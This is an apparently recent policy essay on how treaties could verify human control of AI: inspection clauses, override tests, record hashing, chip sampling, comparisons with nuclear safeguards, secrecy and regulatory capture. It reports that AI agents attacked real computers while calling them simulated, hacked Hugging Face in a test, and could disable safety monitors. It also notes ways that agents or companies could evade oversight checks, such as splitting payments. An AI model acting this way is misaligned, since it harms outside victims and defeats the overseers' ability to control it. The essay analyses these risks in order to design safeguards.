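*How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) treats AI executives' warnings as a reason for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Lawyers could build on existing law, such as the International Court of Justice's ruling in the *Corfu Channel* case, which arose after two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946. The court held that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships, because a state may not knowingly let others use its territory to violate other states' rights.

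A similar claim might succeed against a government that knew a company's AI agents kept breaking into foreign hospitals' computers and did nothing. This law binds the United States and China even if they decline to sign declarations. It would be hard to enforce, because neither country accepts the court's compulsory jurisdiction and several governments doubt that the rule fully applies to computer networks. It also works mainly after the harm has happened.

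The rule also does not specifically require human oversight. A government might meet it by making the company isolate its agents from the internet, even if nobody watched them. Voluntary standards could still influence how a court applies the rule. If most governments expected developers to test their shutdown mechanisms, a government that had never asked for such tests would find it harder to argue that it had been careful.

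### AI agents built to obey treaties

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes building a treaty's rules into the AI agents that states use. Such an agent would carry out its user's instructions unless doing so would breach a designated treaty. For example, if two rival states had agreed not to attack each other's power grids, one state's agent would refuse an officer's order to shut down the other's grid.

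Treaty-following agents could let states make credible promises about what their AI will do. Today a rival might have to monitor how a government instructs its agents, which few governments would accept. If the agents refused unlawful orders, inspectors might need to see fewer of the government's orders. *Treaty-Following AI* also argues that the deploying state should be legally responsible for its agents' actions, and treats the scheme as conditional on solving its technical and legal problems.

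Verifying the agents would still be a serious problem for states. A rival would need evidence that an agent would refuse in a situation nobody had tested, which is difficult to get when the network is opaque. It would also need to know that the agent's government had no second agent without the restriction. Even an agent that read the treaty correctly might misjudge the facts. Claude Mythos 5 attacked real computers while writing that they were simulated, and a treaty-following agent could likewise mistake a real power grid for a simulation.

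A treaty-following agent would sometimes refuse to obey the person in charge of it. If the reasons that matter are the ones the states wrote into the treaty, this refusal is compatible with Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's idea of tracking. But it could breach a clause requiring that a person always be able to override the system, so states that wanted both treaty-following agents and such a clause would have to specify in the treaty which takes priority.

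### Four clauses and what an inspector could observe

If an international inspector visits a company that trains AI models and uses them as agents to make payments for banks, how much the inspector could learn depends on what the treaty requires.

| Clause | What the inspector could observe | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each payment above $10,000 | Whether each payment has a recorded approval | The person may have approved it without reading it |
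| A person can override the system | Whether the agents stop when someone tells them to | Nobody may notice that they need stopping |
| Oversight is "effective" | How many planted errors the overseers catch | The agents' real errors may be harder to spot |
| No training run exceeds a set amount of computing | Where the chips are and how much work they have done | Nobody may be supervising the finished models |

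Inspectors can use approval records to check whether employees had enough time to review payments. If 20 employees approve 40,000 payments in an eight-hour shift, they have at most 14.4 seconds for each on average. Inspectors cannot tell how well the employees used that time, but they can conclude that it was too short to read a long file carefully. The agents might avoid the rule by splitting a $30,000 payment into four of $7,500, so inspectors would need the records of smaller payments too.

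An inspector can test an override by choosing a moment without warning and timing how long the agents take to stop. If all 300 of 300 such tests succeed, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that the override fails less than about 1% of the time in the tested conditions. The tests would not show whether anyone would use the override outside an inspection, because a company could pass them all with an otherwise empty control room if someone came in to press the button.

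The word "effective" comes closest to what people want from oversight, but it is also the hardest to verify. Suppose overseers are tested with planted errors and catch 95% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. If 70% of the errors are easy, they catch about 73% overall, but if only 30% are easy, they catch about 43%. A state that chose its own test could therefore raise its score without improving its oversight. The inspectorate would have to supply the errors from a secret common pool, and the parties would have to agree on a pass mark.

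A computing limit is easier to check because it is a number and requires nothing of the overseers. An H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10^14 operations per second during training, so reaching MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations takes about 29,000 chip-days. A thousand chips would reach it in about a month. Sixteen chips would need about five years, so MIRI's draft can leave such small groups unmonitored.

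The company could obey this limit and still let a model it had already trained make every payment unsupervised. Compliance with the clause that is easiest to check can therefore be the weakest evidence of human control. A limit may protect control indirectly by delaying systems that overseers cannot follow, but this protection would weaken with time. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, after two years a training run at the limit would produce a model that once needed eight times as much computing. MIRI's proposed ban on some research is meant to prevent this, but inspectors would find it much harder to monitor a small group of researchers than a data centre.

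The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and its developer then has extra duties. A treaty could similarly use the amount of computing in training to decide which companies to inspect, and then test whether the overseers there notice planted errors.

### How inspectors could gather evidence

Approval records are weak evidence if a company can rewrite them before an inspection. Inspectors can detect such changes with a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from a file. Changing even one character of the file produces a different string. The company would send the inspectorate the hash of each day's records. Months later, an inspector could ask for one day's records, recalculate the hash and compare the two. If they match, nobody has altered the records since the company sent the hash, and the inspector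 has not had to see any other day's records. The hash does not show that the records were true when the company made them, but the inspector could check them against those of the banks that received the payments.

Resident evaluators can see what happens between inspections. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile plant and Soviet inspectors lived beside one in Utah for up to 13 years. They checked departing vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile but had no general access to the production halls.

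This arrangement would not work at an AI company's gate. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a single disk, and a connection of 10 gigabits per second can send it abroad in about 13 minutes. Evaluators would have to work inside the company, watching tests and reading internal reports. After a few years they might become too sympathetic to their hosts. The American nuclear regulator, which stations inspectors at power plants, for this reason limits how long they stay at one site.

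Incident reports can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. The signatories of the Paris Call recognised the value of sharing timely information about serious "AI control incidents". But the number of reports is a poor measure of safety, because a developer with better monitoring will find more incidents to report. Inspectors can partly correct for this when an incident has an outside victim. In the summer of 2026, for example, AI agents in an OpenAI test hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Hugging Face could report what had happened to its own systems. If an agent disables a safety monitor inside its developer's offices, outsiders may not know about it.

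Chips are relatively easy to track because a few manufacturers make nearly all the advanced ones. Inspectors could register each chip when it leaves the factory, check later that it is where its owner says, and compare a data centre's power use with its declared size. To find out what the chips have been doing, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that they occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors could then examine a sample of chips for traces of a banned run. If such a run used 1,000 of a country's 100,000 chips, the chance that 300 chips picked at random would include at least one of them is

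1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

The sample covers only registered chips, so it would miss a training run on smuggled ones. The snapshots must also be secure against tampering by the chips' owners, who have physical access to the chips and plenty of time.

### Nuclear safeguards and nuclear safety

Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November that people trust technologies such as aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because their makers are accountable for them (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). Nuclear energy is a useful comparison because states check two different aspects of it in very different ways.

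Nuclear safeguards are meant to detect whether a state diverts nuclear material to weapons. States without nuclear weapons that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty must declare all their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Its inspectors measure the material, seal containers, install cameras and compare the results with the state's accounts. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb, so inspectors know how large a discrepancy must be to matter. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared activities. The agency then drew up an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access and lets them take environmental samples.

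The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety covers how states regulate and run their nuclear power plants. Each party reports on its safety measures, normally every three years, and the other parties read the report, ask questions and discuss the answers at a meeting. The convention provides for no inspections or penalties. It requires an effective separation between a country's nuclear regulator and the bodies that promote nuclear power. Japan was a party from the start, but its regulator remained part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power until after the Fukushima accident in 2011. Switzerland later proposed a binding amendment on the safety of plant designs, but the parties could not agree on it and settled for a non-binding declaration in 2015.

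Nuclear safeguards are the better model for a computing limit, since inspectors can count chips much as they count fuel rods. But a swab may pick up traces of nuclear material years later, while a finished calculation may leave only its result and any records that somebody kept. Safeguards also place the fewest requirements on countries that already have nuclear weapons, which choose the facilities they offer for inspection. A frontier AI treaty would have to place its strictest requirements on the leading AI countries, above all the United States and China.

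Effective oversight is more like nuclear safety, because it depends on how well people do their work. Peer review suits oversight and is easier for governments to accept, but Japan's example shows that it may change little. States could make peer review more demanding by testing their overseers on a common set of planted errors and publishing the results. A government whose overseers caught 40% of the errors would then have to explain the gap to one whose overseers caught 80% with the same system.

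### Secrecy

Governments and companies can object that an inspector who learns enough to judge whether people control a model may also learn how to copy it. *Treaty-Following AI* calls this a "security-transparency tradeoff" and treats it as one of the main obstacles to agreements on advanced AI. The problem is most severe for military and intelligence systems, where even a system's tasks may be secret.

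Hashes and chip sampling reduce the problem because inspectors see only a small part of what they are checking. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers another method, managed access. A factory may cover sensitive equipment or switch off its computers during certain inspections, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to demonstrate compliance another way. These methods work better for counting than for judging quality. An inspector cannot plant a realistic error in an intelligence agency's software, for example, without knowing what the agency uses the software for. A treaty might have to leave such tests to a national body and let other states examine only the method, which would require more trust.

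### Competitive disadvantage

A developer that spends three months on tests may lose customers to one that skips them, and a country that follows a treaty may fall behind a rival that ignores it. National law can deal with the first problem. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, who opposes a general pause, outlined legislation that would require frontier AI companies to carry out risk assessments, undergo outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

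If the law applied to every frontier company in a country, none of them would gain by skipping the tests, though companies in other countries would still have an advantage. Evaluators could check the waiting period by comparing the date a model was finished with the date it was first used for research, provided the law defined "much stronger".

Governments could reduce this advantage by controlling access to their markets. Macron told the Barbados summit that access should depend on agreeing to the Paris Call's principles. A foreign developer would then have to choose between avoiding the rules and selling to those countries. Control over market access gives the European Union considerable influence, but little over a model that a company uses only in its own laboratory. The American government might also impose tariffs in response to restrictions on its companies.

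A treaty can also protect its parties by not taking effect until their rivals join. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear test explosions cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and some still have not. For frontier AI, requiring both the United States and China to ratify would reassure each of them, but it would also let either block the treaty.

### Vetoes

The need for consensus creates a similar difficulty, and in November it left open whether the planned rules on autonomous weapons will be binding. The G20 also works by consensus, so any member, including the United States, China or Russia, could weaken the Manchester Compact.

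States that want stronger rules can negotiate without the others, as they did on landmines. But a frontier AI agreement made this way would leave out the home countries of most leading developers. An agreement between the United States and China would cover far more of the problem, and only two governments would have to agree. The 1987 missile treaty shows that two rivals can accept resident inspectors on each other's territory. But smaller states would have no vote in such an agreement, and one of Mottley's complaints was that they had no vote on the rules that already affect them.

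### Whether the rules protect leading companies

Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry has shaped regulation to serve its own interests, for instance by hindering new competitors. There is a reasonable case for this worry. If compliance costs $50 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company with revenue of $50 billion, but half for a company with revenue of $100 million. The largest companies also have the most staff to send to meetings where officials write the standards.

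Some control duties would also favour particular business models. A company can shut down a model that runs only on its own servers, but it cannot recall copies once it has published the parameters. A duty to be able to stop every copy would in effect ban publishing the most capable models. The Paris Call avoids this by limiting the duty to operations within the developer's control. Two of its signatories, Mistral AI and Hugging Face, publish or host models with published parameters.

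Lawmakers can reduce the burden on small companies by applying the rules only above a high threshold of computing or revenue. Amodei's waiting period would probably affect the leading companies first, because they have much stronger models to use in research. Nvidia, on the other side, also has a commercial motive, since it earns more if developers keep buying chips as fast as they can. The charge of regulatory capture is harder to dismiss if the leading companies also write the tests and choose the evaluators. Under the Paris Call, developers need only support evaluation in ways "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so they could keep much of that choice.
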